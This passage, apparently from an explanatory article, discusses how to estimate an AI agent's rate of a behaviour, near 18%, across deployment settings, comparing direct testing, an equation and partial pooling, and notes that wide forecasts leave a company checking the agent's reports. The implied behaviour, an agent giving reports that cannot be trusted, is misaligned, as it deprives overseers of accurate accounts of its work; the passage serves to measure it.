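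Without the equation, users can still measure the agent's behaviour directly. If a company plans to use the agent in only three settings, 200 independent runs in each would measure a rate near 18% to within about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. An equation is most useful when there are too many settings to test. If C failed there, the researchers could fall back on partial pooling, but its forecast for a new environment with a deadline ran from 6% to 45% in the earlier example. That range is too wide for many decisions, and a company that needs a narrower one would have to keep checking the agent's reports.
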